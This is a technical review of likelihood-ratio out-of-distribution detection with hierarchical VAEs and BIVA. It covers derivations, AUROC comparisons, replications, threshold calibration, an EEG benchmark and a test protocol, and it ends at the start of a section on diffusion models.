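The part in braces is the loss in reconstruction when the model generates the lower layers, and the last part is the penalty for inferring them. This penalty is never negative, so the loss in reconstruction is at least as large as the score. A set of slides on *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (Havtorn, Hauberg and colleagues, 2021) describes the reconstruction terms as cancelling, but the terms that cancel are the two log p(x) terms.

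(With the bottom-up encoder this decomposition is only approximate, because the program passes on the means of the lower layers when it computes L^(>k) and samples them when it computes the ELBO.)

The KL term of the upper layers cancels, which is a drawback. Suppose an image gives the top layer values far outside the range of normal images, adding 50 nats to the KL term. Both bounds include those 50 nats, so they cancel in the score. The score measures how well the upper layers predict the rest of the image, so an image with an unusual combination of upper-layer values can still score as normal if the decoder reconstructs it correctly from them. The paper's abstract describes the score as requiring data to be in-distribution at all feature levels, but a single LLR^(>k) does not check all of them. A detector could keep the cancelled term as a second statistic with almost no extra computation.

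In his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty and the Medical Interview*, Havtorn (2024) describes the ratio as a score that "alleviates" the effect of low-level features. That description fits the derivation better than the claim that the ratio removes the reliance on the likelihood.

### When subtraction makes a difference

In the earlier example of an image with coarse deviations C and fine deviations F from its template, subtracting the two formulas gives

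LLR^(>1) = constant + 49.5 C + 45 F

The bound L^(>1) weights C and F equally, at 50 each, so the ratio ranks images nearly as the bound does. The flat foreign image scores 4.5 standard deviations above the normal one, compared with 4.3 under the bound. The blurred normal image again scores as more normal than the sharp one, by 450 nats. The subtraction matters little here because, across normal images, L^(>1) varies about 30 times as much as the ELBO.

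The trained models differ in this respect. The next table shows the average scores implied by the average bounds, in bits per dimension. For the grey-scale model, the normal data are FashionMNIST and the anomalies are MNIST. For the other two models, they are CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

| Model | k | Normal data | Anomalies | Difference | Part of it from the ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical VAE, grey-scale | 1 | 0.056 | 0.284 | 0.228 | 0.103 |
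| Hierarchical VAE, grey-scale | 2 | 0.159 | 0.564 | 0.405 | 0.103 |
| Hierarchical VAE, colour | 1 | 14.06 | 7.58 | −6.48 | 1.12 |
| Hierarchical VAE, colour | 2 | 50.56 | 61.38 | 10.82 | 1.12 |
| BIVA | 1 | 5.28 | 4.27 | −1.01 | 1.11 |
| BIVA | 2 | 16.24 | 22.75 | 6.51 | 1.11 |
| BIVA | 3 | 33.84 | 56.65 | 22.81 | 1.11 |

On the grey-scale pair at k = 1, the average digit scores five times as high as the average garment, though its L^(>1) bound in bits is only 26% higher. Almost half of the difference in score comes from the ELBO. Digits have a higher ELBO than garments, which made the ELBO fail as a score on its own but helps here because the ELBO enters the ratio with a plus sign.

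On the colour pair, both models rank the two sets wrongly at k = 1 and correctly at k = 2. At k = 2, however, the ELBO contributes only a sixth of the difference between the sets' scores for BIVA and a tenth for the hierarchical VAE. Most of the difference is already present in L^(>2).

The colour model also gives a correct order at k = 3, with average scores of 71.96 and 91.28. The paper gives conflicting layer counts, so it is unclear whether the model infers anything from the image at this setting. The published code, *hvae oodd*, and the slides both specify three layers, which suggests that it does not. If so, the averages are further apart than at k = 2 even though no upper layer is used. No AUROC is available for k = 3, so we can't tell how much of the detection at k = 2 depends on inferring the top layer.

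### Detection results

With the ratio as the score and one sample per bound, the model trained on FashionMNIST reached an AUROC of 0.964 on MNIST. Importance sampling of the ELBO raised this to 0.984 with 250 samples and, according to the appendix, 0.986 with 1,000. To catch 80% of the digits, the detector would have to flag 3.6% of the clothes with one sample, 1.3% with 250 and 1.1% with 1,000. Havtorn and colleagues expected steady improvement with more samples. These figures are consistent with that, though nearly all the improvement comes from the first 250.

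With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN as the anomalies, the simple hierarchical VAE scored 0.811 and BIVA scored 0.891. To catch 80% of the house numbers, the first model would flag 39.4% of the normal photographs and the second 17.2%. The paper lists the 0.811 twice, once with no label for importance sampling and once among the results for 1,000 draws, so the effect of importance sampling on colour images is unclear.

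The table compares the ratio with the bounds for the hierarchical VAEs, using 1,000 importance samples. The last column gives the k used in the ratio.

| Normal data | Anomalies | ELBO | Better of L^(>1) and L^(>2) | Ratio | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.083 | 0.693 | 0.811 | 2 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.988 | 0.939 | 1 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.268 | 0.712 | 0.986 | 1 |
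| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 0.690 | 0.844 | 0.974 | 1 |
| FashionMNIST | notMNIST | 0.916 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 1 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot, inverted | 0.261 | 0.557 | 0.954 | 1 |
| FashionMNIST | SmallNORB | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 2 |
| FashionMNIST | SmallNORB, inverted | 0.965 | 0.997 | 0.941 | 2 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1 |
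| MNIST | Omniglot, inverted | 0.862 | 0.923 | 0.944 | 1 |
| MNIST | SmallNORB, inverted | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 1 |

The ratio's results never fall below 0.8 on these pairs, while the ELBO's range from 0.083 to 1.000. This consistency is the best argument for using the score when the type of anomaly is not known in advance.

L^(>2) detected the original Omniglot characters perfectly and the inverted ones hardly at all, which suggested that it responded to brightness. The ratio detects both, but this doesn't prove that it responds to the unfamiliar content, because the inverted characters also have a much higher ELBO than clothes, and that alone raises their scores.

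On the three pairs in the table where the ELBO's AUROC is above 0.99, the ratio does somewhat worse. For CIFAR-10 photographs under the SVHN model, the false alarm rate when catching 80% of the anomalies is 0.4% with the ELBO and 5.2% with the ratio. This happens because the ELBO has a plus sign in the ratio, so the photographs' lower likelihood relative to the house numbers counts against their being anomalies, when it should count in favor.

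Havtorn and colleagues acknowledge that the score would probably fail if the anomalies differ only in low-level statistics. For such cases they suggest a complementary bound, L^(<l), which infers the layers below l from the image and draws the others from the prior. A derivation like that of L^(>k) gives

L^(<l)(x) = E[ log p(x|z) + log p(z<l|z≥l) − log q(z<l|x) ]

(The formula in their appendix has two extra factors, p(z<l) and p(z≥l), inside the logarithm.) They also propose the difference L^(<l) − L^(>k) as a more general ratio. They did not test either of these.

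The scores appear to depend heavily on what each model has learned. The AUROCs in the two directions of the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test sum to 1.750 for the ratio, 1.439 for L^(>2) and 1.075 for the ELBO, although the ratio used a different k in each direction. In the control, which compared training and test images from the same source, the ratio's AUROC was between 0.469 and 0.515 for all four models, close to chance as it should be. However, the CIFAR-10 control used k = 1, not the k = 2 used to detect SVHN.

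### An unexplained gain on colour images

The improvement over L^(>k) is easy to understand on the grey-scale pair, where the two bounds have similar sizes, but harder to understand on colour images.

For BIVA, the slides by Havtorn and colleagues give AUROCs of 0.090 for the ELBO, 0.183 for L^(>1), 0.719 for L^(>2) and 0.891 for the ratio at k = 2. L^(>2) therefore ranks 28.1% of the pairs wrongly and the ratio 10.9%, so the subtraction must have corrected at least 61% of the pairs that L^(>2) ranked wrongly.

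The likelihood-ratio score can correct a wrongly ranked pair only if the L^(>2) values of the two images are closer together than their ELBOs. The average ELBOs of the two datasets differ by 1.1 bits per dimension. The L^(>2) values average 19.7 and 25.1, and they probably spread over many bits. The reported gain would require the two L^(>2) values in most wrongly ranked pairs to be within a bit or two of each other.

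That could happen if L^(>2) is nearly the same for most images and a few extreme ones raise the averages. The two AUROCs may also have used different estimates of L^(>2). The published evaluation script has a separate setting for the number of importance samples in the ELBO, but according to the appendix, all results, including those for L^(>k), used 1,000. If importance sampling tightened L^(>2) when it was used as a score but not in the ratio, the comparison would not isolate the effect of the subtraction. Computing both scores from the same draws and comparing their histograms would settle this.

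### Comparison with other detectors

Havtorn and colleagues compare the ratio with published results for other scores, and this table gives a selection of the AUROCs. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's classifier features lie from those of the known classes. Outlier exposure trains the detector on examples of other images.

| Score | Model | FashionMNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
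|---|---|---|---|
| LLR^(>k) | Hierarchical VAE | 0.984 | 0.811 |
| LLR^(>k) | BIVA | – | 0.891 |
| Likelihood regret | VAE | 0.988 | 0.875 |
| WAIC | Five VAEs | 0.766 | – |
| WAIC | Five Glow models | – | 1.000 |
| Background ratio | PixelCNN | 0.994 | 0.930 |
| Background ratio | VAE | 0.924 | 0.265 |
| Input complexity | Glow | 0.998 | 0.950 |
| Input complexity | Hierarchical VAE | – | 0.833 |
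| Mahalanobis distance | DenseNet classifier | 0.986 | 0.991 |
| Outlier exposure | – | – | 0.984 |

The ratio and likelihood regret perform about equally well. Regret is ahead by 0.004 on the first pair, and the ratio with BIVA is ahead by 0.016 on the second. The models differ and the table gives no variation between runs, so neither difference is meaningful.

The paper claims more than this table supports. It describes the ratio as better than WAIC with Glow, but the only Glow result listed for WAIC is a perfect 1.000, which other groups failed to reproduce. It also describes the ratio as better than every method that uses class labels or synthetic anomalies. This is nearly true on clothes and digits, where only the Mahalanobis distance matches or slightly exceeds the ratio, and simpler classifier scores do far worse (the highest class probability, for example, reaches 0.734). On the colour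 pair, the Mahalanobis distance does much better than the ratio.

The paper's WAIC figure of 0.628 for an ensemble of PixelCNN models on CIFAR-10 against SVHN looks like a copying error. The paper credits the figure to Ren and colleagues, who reported that value for their DNA experiment.

In the fairest comparison, which uses the same hierarchical VAE for both scores, subtracting the compressed file size gave 0.833 on SVHN, slightly better than the likelihood ratio's 0.811. The subtraction also needs only the ordinary likelihood and a standard compressor. The background ratio fell from 0.930 with PixelCNN to 0.265 with a VAE, so results from autoregressive models and flows may not carry over to VAEs.

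Havtorn and colleagues classify input complexity and the background ratio as methods that use prior knowledge of the anomalies. They argue that the choice of compressor builds in assumptions about the data, and that Ren and colleagues tuned their background model on known anomalies. By that standard, the published results for LLR^(>k) also belong in this group, because the choice of k relied on the test anomalies.

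### Choosing k

Havtorn and colleagues report the k with the highest AUROC for each anomaly set. For the same FashionMNIST model, this is k = 1 for MNIST and k = 2 for SmallNORB. Someone running a detector can't choose k this way, because computing an AUROC requires labelled anomalies.

The choice of k can greatly affect detection. At k = 1, both colour models give SVHN lower average scores than CIFAR-10, when SVHN should score higher. The three-layer model of Li and colleagues detected SVHN much better with k = 2 than with k = 1. The k with the largest scores, or with the largest difference between averages, is not always the best choice. On the grey-scale pair, the averages differ by 0.405 bits at k = 2 and 0.228 bits at k = 1, but k = 1 gave the higher AUROC.

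For practical use, the paper proposes a rule that needs only normal data:

1. Compute LLR^(>k) for every k on held-out normal images, and keep the distribution of scores for each k.
2. Compute LLR^(>k) for every k on the new input.
3. Flag the input if its score differs significantly from the normal distribution for any k.
4. If it differs for several values of k, use the one with the largest deviation.

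Raw scores are not comparable between levels. BIVA's average score for normal photographs is 5.28 bits per dimension at k = 1 and 33.84 at k = 3. A program would have to rank each score among those of the normal images, or standardise it, before comparing deviations.

Testing several levels also causes more false alarms. If each of nine levels in a ten-layer BIVA flags 1% of normal images, the combined rule flags up to 9% of them. To prevent this, the builder can set a single threshold on the largest deviation across levels, using held-out normal images. This somewhat reduces sensitivity at the level that would have worked best.

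The rule also does not specify whether unusually low scores count as deviations. If they do, even the reversed scores at k = 1 could help detect SVHN. But a two-sided test needs a higher upper threshold to keep the same false alarm rate.

Havtorn and colleagues suggest that choosing k separately for each input might give slightly better results than their published ones, but they did not report any results for this. The published AUROCs are better read as the performance of a detector whose builder happened to pick the right k. One way to avoid choosing k is to use the adaptive ratio of Li and colleagues, which combines all levels.

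### Computing cost

For a fixed k, the score requires two passes through the encoder and decoder, one for each bound. Havtorn and colleagues count L − 1 passes to evaluate all levels of a model with L layers, but this appears to leave out the pass for the ELBO. A ten-layer BIVA would need nine passes per image by their count, or ten if the ELBO pass has to be added.

The paper gives the running time as O(DL) for an image with D pixel values and a model with L layers. This covers one pass, if the time for a pass is proportional to both D and L. Checking every level takes about L passes, or O(DL²) time. The difference hardly matters for three layers, but the builder of a very deep model might test only some of the levels.

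Importance sampling takes more computation. With 250 draws, the program evaluates the sampled layers and the decoder 250 times for the ELBO alone, and AUROC on the grey-scale pair rises by 0.02. A detector with little computing time could reasonably use a single draw, or reserve importance sampling for inputs near the threshold.

The ratio's main advantage over likelihood regret is that it needs no optimisation at scoring time. The program can process a large batch of images in parallel, and the batch may mix normal and anomalous inputs, whereas the typicality test needs batches from a single source. The ratio also requires only one trained model, while the background ratio requires two.

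Each model needs training only once. On a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, this took about two days for the hierarchical VAE and about a week for BIVA, which had the better AUROC on SVHN.

### Sampling noise

Both bounds are estimates from random draws, so the same image gets a slightly different score each time. The variance of the score is

Var(LLR) = Var(ELBO) + Var(L^(>k)) − 2 Cov(ELBO, L^(>k))

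Havtorn and colleagues expect the covariance between the two bounds to be positive, because both contain log p(x) and share part of the KL term. The variance of the score would then be smaller than the sum of the bounds' variances. They also report a measurement, but they describe the score's variance as both larger and smaller than that of the ELBO. Presumably one of these comparisons should be with L^(>k).

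Their argument about log p(x) applies to differences between images. For a fixed image, log p(x) is constant, so it can't contribute to the covariance. If the program estimates the two bounds from independent draws, the covariance of the sampling errors is zero, and the score is noisier than either bound.

The builder can create a positive covariance by using the same random numbers for the upper layers in both bounds. However, this does not reduce the noise from generating the lower layers, which is probably most of the total. In the illustrative example, the noise from a single draw was larger than the natural spread between normal images. Averaging L^(>k) over N draws divides its variance by N, which may be a better use of computing time than tightening the ELBO. A simple check is to score the same normal images several times and compare the variation between repeats with the variation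 between images.

### Replications

Other groups have obtained similar results with the ratio, but with considerable variation. Williamson and colleagues retrained the original layout and compared the mean AUROC over several runs:

| Normal data | Anomalies | Published | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.984 | 0.917 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 0.974 | 0.987 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.999 | 0.892 |
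| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.811 | 0.873 |

The retrained models did better on two pairs and worse on the other two. The largest drop was on MNIST against FashionMNIST, which the original model's plain ELBO already separated perfectly. The different output distribution for grey-scale images may explain part of the change, but not the result on SVHN, where the standard deviation between runs was 0.127. The published 0.811 is well within one standard deviation of the retrained result. The difference of 0.080 between the hierarchical VAE and BIVA is also smaller than one standard deviation, so the published figures alone do not establish that the larger model detects SVHN better.

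Li and colleagues also got AUROCs well above 0.5 on SVHN when they scored an ordinary hierarchical VAE, a ladder VAE and BIVA with k = 2. Three groups have therefore found that the ratio reverses the ELBO's failure on this pair, although the AUROC for any single trained model is hard to predict.

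## Setting a threshold and testing what the detector misses

The AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds, but a working detector needs a single threshold. Havtorn and colleagues suggest choosing the one that gives a tolerable false positive rate on normal test data. This requires no anomalies, but it sets only the false positive rate. To find out what share of anomalies the detector catches, someone has to test it on anomalies.

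### A threshold from normal data

Suppose the builder accepts false alarms on a share α of normal inputs. The threshold then takes four steps:

1. Set aside n normal inputs that played no part in training. These form the calibration set.
2. Score them with the same settings that the detector will use later, including the number of random draws.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
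4. Flag a new input if its score is higher than this value.

If a new normal input comes from the same source as the calibration set, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 possible ranks, so the chance of a false alarm is at most α. With n = 1,000 and α = 1%, the threshold is the 991st score and the chance is 10/1,001. This chance is an average over possible calibration sets. The actual rate for a single set of 1,000 inputs varies around 1% with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, or about 0.1 with 10,000 inputs. A target of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration inputs.

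The settings in step 2 matter because using more importance samples raises the average ELBO estimate, and with it the likelihood ratio. A threshold set with single samples would therefore be too low for a detector that uses 250, and would cause extra false alarms. The threshold would also be too low if it were set on training images and the model fits those better than new images.

Normal inputs are often less independent than the calculation assumes. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) used normal validation data to set the threshold for a detector of unfamiliar brain recordings. They aimed for 1% false alarms and got 1.5% on the test data. The recordings consisted of two-second segments, and the test segments came from people not in the validation data. Segments from one person resemble each other, so a large validation set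 may represent only a few people, which could explain the higher rate.

### Testing several values of k

The rule that Havtorn and colleagues propose flags an input if LLR^(>k) deviates for any k, which makes false alarms more frequent. With three values of k and a 5% false alarm rate for each, the overall rate would be

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

if the three tests were independent. The three ratios all contain the same ELBO, so they will probably flag many of the same images, and the true rate is then somewhere between 5% and 14.3%.

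The simplest correction divides the allowed overall error rate by the number of tests. With three tests, one for each k, allowing 1.67% per test keeps the overall rate at or below 5%, regardless of how the scores depend on each other. If the tests were independent, each could be allowed 1.70%, which is only slightly higher. A detector that also flags unusually low scores runs six tests and can allow only 0.83% for each.

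This correction is too strict if the tests overlap heavily. A single threshold on the largest deviation avoids the problem. To compare deviations across levels, the detector converts each score to a p-value, (1 + m)/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration inputs and m is the number that score at least as high, and keeps the smallest of the three. The builder computes this smallest p-value for each input in a second set of held-out normal inputs and sets the threshold so that 5% of the values fall below it. With 1,000 calibration inputs, however, no p-value can be below 1/1,001, and dividing an overall target of 0.1% among three tests requires at least 2,999 inputs.

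### False alarms when anomalies are rare

Published tests use equal numbers of normal and anomalous images, but anomalies may be rare in practice. If one input in 1,000 is an anomaly, 10,000 inputs contain 10 anomalies and 9,990 normal inputs. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, BIVA with the ratio score has a false positive rate of 17.2% at the threshold that detects 80% of anomalies (FPR80). At that threshold it would catch 8 of the 10 anomalies and raise about 1,718 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 216 would be real.

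This calculation treats anomalies as the positive class. Havtorn and colleagues do not state this outright, but they describe the false positive rate as measured on normal data, which implies it. With the opposite convention, 17.2% would be the share of anomalies that pass when the detector accepts 80% of normal images. The detector would then catch about 8 anomalies and raise 1,998 false alarms, which is no better.

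The table repeats the calculation for other published results, again with 80% of the anomalies caught.

| Normal data | Anomalies | Model and score | FPR80 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | BIVA, ratio | 17.2% | 1,718 | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Hierarchical VAE, ratio | 39.4% | 3,936 | 0.2% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | Hierarchical VAE, ratio | 1.1% | 110 | 6.8% |
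| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Hierarchical VAE, ratio | 5.2% | 519 | 1.5% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Hierarchical VAE, ELBO | 0.4% | 40 | 16.7% |

Even on clothes and digits, where the AUROC is 0.986, the detector raises about 14 false alarms for every digit it catches. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.08%. A rate that low is also hard to measure, because 10,000 normal images would produce only about eight false alarms, so the standard error would be roughly a third of the estimate.

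The AUPRC does not solve this problem, although people often recommend it for rare events. BIVA's AUPRC of 0.875 was measured on an even mix of photographs and house-number images. In that mix, 82% of the alarms at the 80% threshold are real, compared with 0.5% when one image in 1,000 is an anomaly.

A threshold that catches more anomalies also raises more false alarms. When Williamson and colleagues retrained the original layout on CIFAR-10, catching 80% of the house numbers meant flagging 23.8% of normal photographs on average, and catching 95% meant flagging 42.8%. The 23.8% average had a standard deviation of 25.1 percentage points between runs, so two detectors with the same design could differ by thousands of false alarms per 10,000 normal photographs.

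### When the plain bound already works

The ratio corrects a bias of the ELBO, but on some pairs that bias helps. With SVHN as normal data and CIFAR-10 as anomalies, the ELBO has an AUROC of 0.992, the ratio 0.939 and L^(>2) only 0.746. The false alarm rates differ more. This table gives the FPR80 in percent for four pairs, using the published k for the ratio.

| Normal data | Anomalies | ELBO | L^(>1) | L^(>2) | Ratio |
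|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 46.8 | 5.2 |
| FashionMNIST | SmallNORB, inverted | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| MNIST | KMNIST | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| MNIST | Omniglot, inverted | 20.5 | 5.6 | 41.1 | 5.7 |

On the first pair, the ratio produces 13 times as many false alarms as the ELBO. L^(>2) is perfect on one pair but flags over 40% of the normal images on two others.

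Havtorn and colleagues attribute the asymmetry between the two directions to the variety of the training data. A model trained on complex images has to learn many low-level features, which also describe simple images well. A model trained on simple images learns fewer, so it gives complex images a low likelihood. The ELBO of a model trained on SVHN therefore detects photographs by the same local detail that the likelihood ratio was meant to discount.

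One remedy is to use both scores and split the allowed false-alarm rate between them, for example 0.5% each if the builder accepts 1% in total. Under the SVHN model, the ELBO threshold alone would still catch at least 80% of the photographs. Under the CIFAR-10 model, the ELBO would catch almost no house numbers, so its half of the false alarms would be wasted. That waste seems acceptable when the builder doesn't know whether the anomalies will be simpler or more complex than the normal data.

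The ratio can also fail on an easy pair because of how a particular training run turns out. With MNIST as normal data, the published ratio separated KMNIST almost perfectly (0.999). When Williamson and colleagues retrained the same layout, it averaged 0.873, and detecting 80% of KMNIST images meant flagging 22.8% of normal digits. They used a different output distribution, which may partly explain the drop, but another layout trained with the same change scored 1.000 after rounding.

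### Low-level and local anomalies

Havtorn and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio assumes anomalies differ from normal data in their content. A blurred lens, electronic noise or a faulty sensor breaks this assumption because the content stays the same. A one-sided threshold can also miss an anomaly whose score is far from normal. In the earlier example, the blurred image's ELBO was 6.7 standard deviations from normal, but in the direction that such a threshold accepts.

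The complementary bound of Havtorn and colleagues, L^(<l), reverses the roles of the layers. It splits into a reconstruction term and a KL term:

L^(<l)(x) = E[ log p(x|z) ] − E[ KL( q(z<l|x) ‖ p(z<l|z≥l) ) ]

For l = 2, the encoder infers only z1. The KL term then compares the local detail in this image with the detail that the model expects in a random image. Unusual texture should make this term large whatever the picture shows. (The paper says that the bound equals the ELBO at l = L. By its own definition the top layer would still come from the prior there, so l would have to be L + 1.)

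Havtorn and colleagues expect L^(<l) to detect large deviations from the prior in the upper layers as well. This does not follow from the formula, because layers drawn from the prior have no KL term. The bound also keeps the reconstruction term, so it may still be higher for smooth images, and a detector for blur would need a two-sided threshold.

The combined score they suggest, L^(<l) − L^(>k), has another problem. Unfamiliar content raises the score by lowering the second bound, but unusual texture lowers both bounds and could move the score either way. Using a separate threshold for each bound would avoid this. Before trying either proposal, a builder should test a two-sided threshold on the ELBO, which is simpler.

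Small defects are another likely weakness, because the score is a sum over the whole image. For BIVA at k = 2, the average SVHN image scores 6.51 bits per dimension above the average CIFAR-10 photograph, or about 20,000 bits per image. A scratch covering 1% of the pixel values would have to add about 645 bits per value to raise the score as much. With a logistic output whose scale parameter is one intensity level, even an error from black to white adds only about 368 bits. The detector might still catch the scratch if normal scores varied little, but examining the reconstruction error region by region seems more promising for industrial inspection.

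### The EEG benchmark

Bomatter and Gouk tested low-level anomalies systematically, though with a different kind of generative model and on electroencephalography (EEG) signals instead of images. EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They used two clinical collections, TUAB with more than 2,300 participants and CAUEEG with 1,122. Each segment had 19 channels and 200 time points, or 3,800 values, close to the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

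Their model was a continuous normalising flow trained by flow matching, in which a network learns to move Gaussian noise gradually towards the data. They made anomalies by altering the normal test segments in five ways that can happen by accident in practice:

- resampling the signal at a higher rate than the model expects, which makes it look smoother,
- shuffling the order of the channels,
- changing the reference electrode against which the voltages are measured,
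- removing low frequencies with a high-pass filter, and
- removing high frequencies with a low-pass filter.

Each alteration came in three versions. The table gives AUROCs on TUAB for a selection. Typicality is the single-input version of the typical-set test, and DoSE is the density-of-states method. Signal in the Noise (SITN) runs the flow backwards and checks whether the resulting noise looks like a sample from a Gaussian.

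| Alteration | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling to 200 Hz | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.989 |
| Two channels swapped | 0.607 | 0.521 | 0.543 | 0.754 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.942 |
| Bipolar reference | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.962 | 0.996 |
| High-pass filter, 2 Hz | 0.475 | 0.504 | 0.503 | 0.604 |
| High-pass filter, 8 Hz | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.872 |
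| Low-pass filter, 45 Hz | 0.461 | 0.507 | 0.505 | 0.822 |
| Low-pass filter, 15 Hz | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 |

The strongest low-pass filter is the closest counterpart to blurring a photograph. The filtered segment had the higher likelihood in 98.4% of pairs, a more complete reversal than on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Typicality corrected this because it also flags likelihoods that are too high, but it performed close to chance on the mildest filter. In the unaltered test data, the segments with the highest likelihoods had completely flat channels, which a disconnected electrode could produce. A likelihood detector would score such a signal as especially normal. More training data made the likelihood worse at detecting resampled segments.

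SITN performed best in all 15 conditions on TUAB. On CAUEEG, DoSE beat it in six, including two channel-shuffling conditions that the discussion of the results leaves out. Bomatter and Gouk both introduced SITN and ran this comparison, so an independent one would be valuable.

Scores from a classifier did much worse. Using the highest class probability as the score gave AUROCs between 0.383 and 0.752 on TUAB. A distance in the classifier's feature space detected changes of reference fairly well but ranked high-pass filtered segments as more normal than the originals, with an AUROC as low as 0.153 on CAUEEG.

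The benchmark also tested whether filtering out anomalies helps a classifier that separates normal from abnormal EEGs. The classifier's accuracy was 80.5% on unaltered segments and 67.5% on an equal mixture of unaltered and resampled ones, which implies about 54.5% on the resampled segments alone. When SITN filtered the mixture, accuracy on the accepted segments returned to 80.7%. The published figures imply that SITN rejected 99.5% of the resampled segments and 1.5% of the unaltered ones. At these rates, if only one segment in 1,000 were anomalous, SITN would raise about 15 false alarms for every anomaly it caught.

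Detecting a difference is not always useful. In a smaller experiment, Bomatter and Gouk trained on one of nine participants, and SITN clearly separated the other eight from that person. The classifier was considerably less accurate on six of the eight than on the training participant, but it was more accurate on the other two, so rejecting their recordings would have discarded some of its most accurate predictions.

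The benchmark doesn't test the likelihood ratio directly because it contains no hierarchical VAE, but it does suggest a prediction to check, that the ratio will detect shuffled channels better than filtered signals. Filters mostly change fine detail, where the ratio should be weak, while shuffling leaves each signal intact but changes how the signals are arranged, which upper layers might represent.

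### Near-OOD anomalies

Neither Havtorn and colleagues nor Williamson and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as an anomaly set for their CIFAR-10 models. The closest evidence for hierarchical models comes from two experiments described earlier. The informative VAE of Li and colleagues detected scenes and flowers only weakly. Cui and colleagues inferred every layer to compute their score, and their results depended strongly on which digit they left out of training. Neither result is encouraging for a detector that must recognise a new kind of object in an otherwise familiar photograph.

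Williamson and colleagues argue that how latent dimensions are divided among layers should matter most for near-OOD data, since easy anomalies differ in so many ways that even a poor representation is enough to detect them. Their results illustrate the point about easy anomalies. A FashionMNIST model with layers of 13, 6 and 13 dimensions had an AUROC of 1.000 on Omniglot and 0.978 on notMNIST, but only 0.569 on MNIST, with a standard deviation of 0.330 between runs. Testing only on Omniglot and notMNIST would have missed that the detector barely works on MNIST.

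The same can happen with colour images. One CIFAR-10 model, with layers of 42, 91 and 91 dimensions, scored 0.733 on CelebA faces and 0.287 on SVHN. A good result on one anomaly set is therefore weak evidence of a good result on another, and near-OOD sets need separate tests.

### A test protocol

A builder can check most of these weaknesses before relying on the detector:

1. **Separate the data.** Use different normal inputs for training, for calibrating the threshold and for measuring false alarms. If several inputs come from one person, machine or recording, keep them in the same part.
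2. **Fix the detector first.** Choose k, the number of draws and the threshold before looking at the test anomalies. If k was chosen with the help of some anomalies, leave those out of the final test.
3. **Test both directions.** Train a second model with the two datasets in swapped roles. Compare the ratio with the ELBO and with compressed file size, which reveal whether simplicity alone explains a good result.
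4. **Corrupt normal inputs.** Apply blur, noise, changes of brightness and flat or missing regions at several strengths, and score each altered input beside its original. Include mild versions, since the strongest ones are often easy.
5. **Add near-OOD sets.** For a CIFAR-10 model, CIFAR-100 requires no retraining. If no suitable set exists, leave one category out of training and use it as the anomaly.
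6. **Repeat the training.** Three runs or more give an idea of the variation. This is expensive, since Williamson and colleagues needed over 200 hours on one graphics card for each colour model, and three runs in both directions would take at least 50 days on such a card.
7. **Report counts.** For each anomaly set, give the share caught at the chosen threshold and the worst run as well as the average. Then convert the false positive rate into expected false alarms at a realistic frequency of anomalies.

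## Anomaly scores from diffusion models and pretrained features

Diffusion models and pretrained encoders can also score an image by something coarser than its pixels. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and heavy noise hides fine detail. A pretrained encoder turns an image into a list of features, and a detector can learn what the features of normal images look like. Researchers have tested both kinds of model on CIFAR-100 and other near-OOD sets, but have mostly not tested hierarchical VAEs on them.

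### Noise levels as latent layers

A diffusion model is a latent-variable model with many layers, each of which is the image itself with some noise added. For a stack of L layers, the noising rule that Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use becomes

z_l = α_l x + σ_l ε, with α_l² + σ_l² = 1

where ε is standard Gaussian noise. The lowest layer z1 is almost clean, and the top layer zL is almost pure noise. To generate an image, the model draws zL from a Gaussian, and a trained network then removes a little noise at each step. The model's distribution therefore has the same form as that of a hierarchical VAE.

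Inference also follows the familiar top-down order. But there is no encoder to train, because the noising rule fixes each layer's distribution, given the image and the layer above, as a Gaussian. The ELBO is

ELBO(x) = E_q[ log p(x|z1) − Σ KL( q(z(l−1)|z_l, x) ‖ p(z(l−1)|z_l) ) ] − KL( q(zL|x) ‖ p(zL) )

with the sum running from l = 2 to L. Each term in the sum reduces to a weighted squared error between the noise in z_l and the network's prediction of it.

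The L^(>k) bound applies directly to diffusion models. To infer only the layers above k, a program adds noise to the image to get z(k+1). The model then denoises the result, which amounts to drawing the k lowest layers from the conditional prior.

The earlier template example shows what adding noise discards. Its coarse coordinates had variance 1 and its fine ones 0.09. If α² = 0.9 and σ² = 0.1, the noisy image determines 90% of the coarse variance and 45% of the fine variance. If α² and σ² are both 0.5, it determines 50% of the coarse variance but only 8% of the fine. The model has to fill in the rest from what it has learned about normal images.

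### Where the analogy breaks

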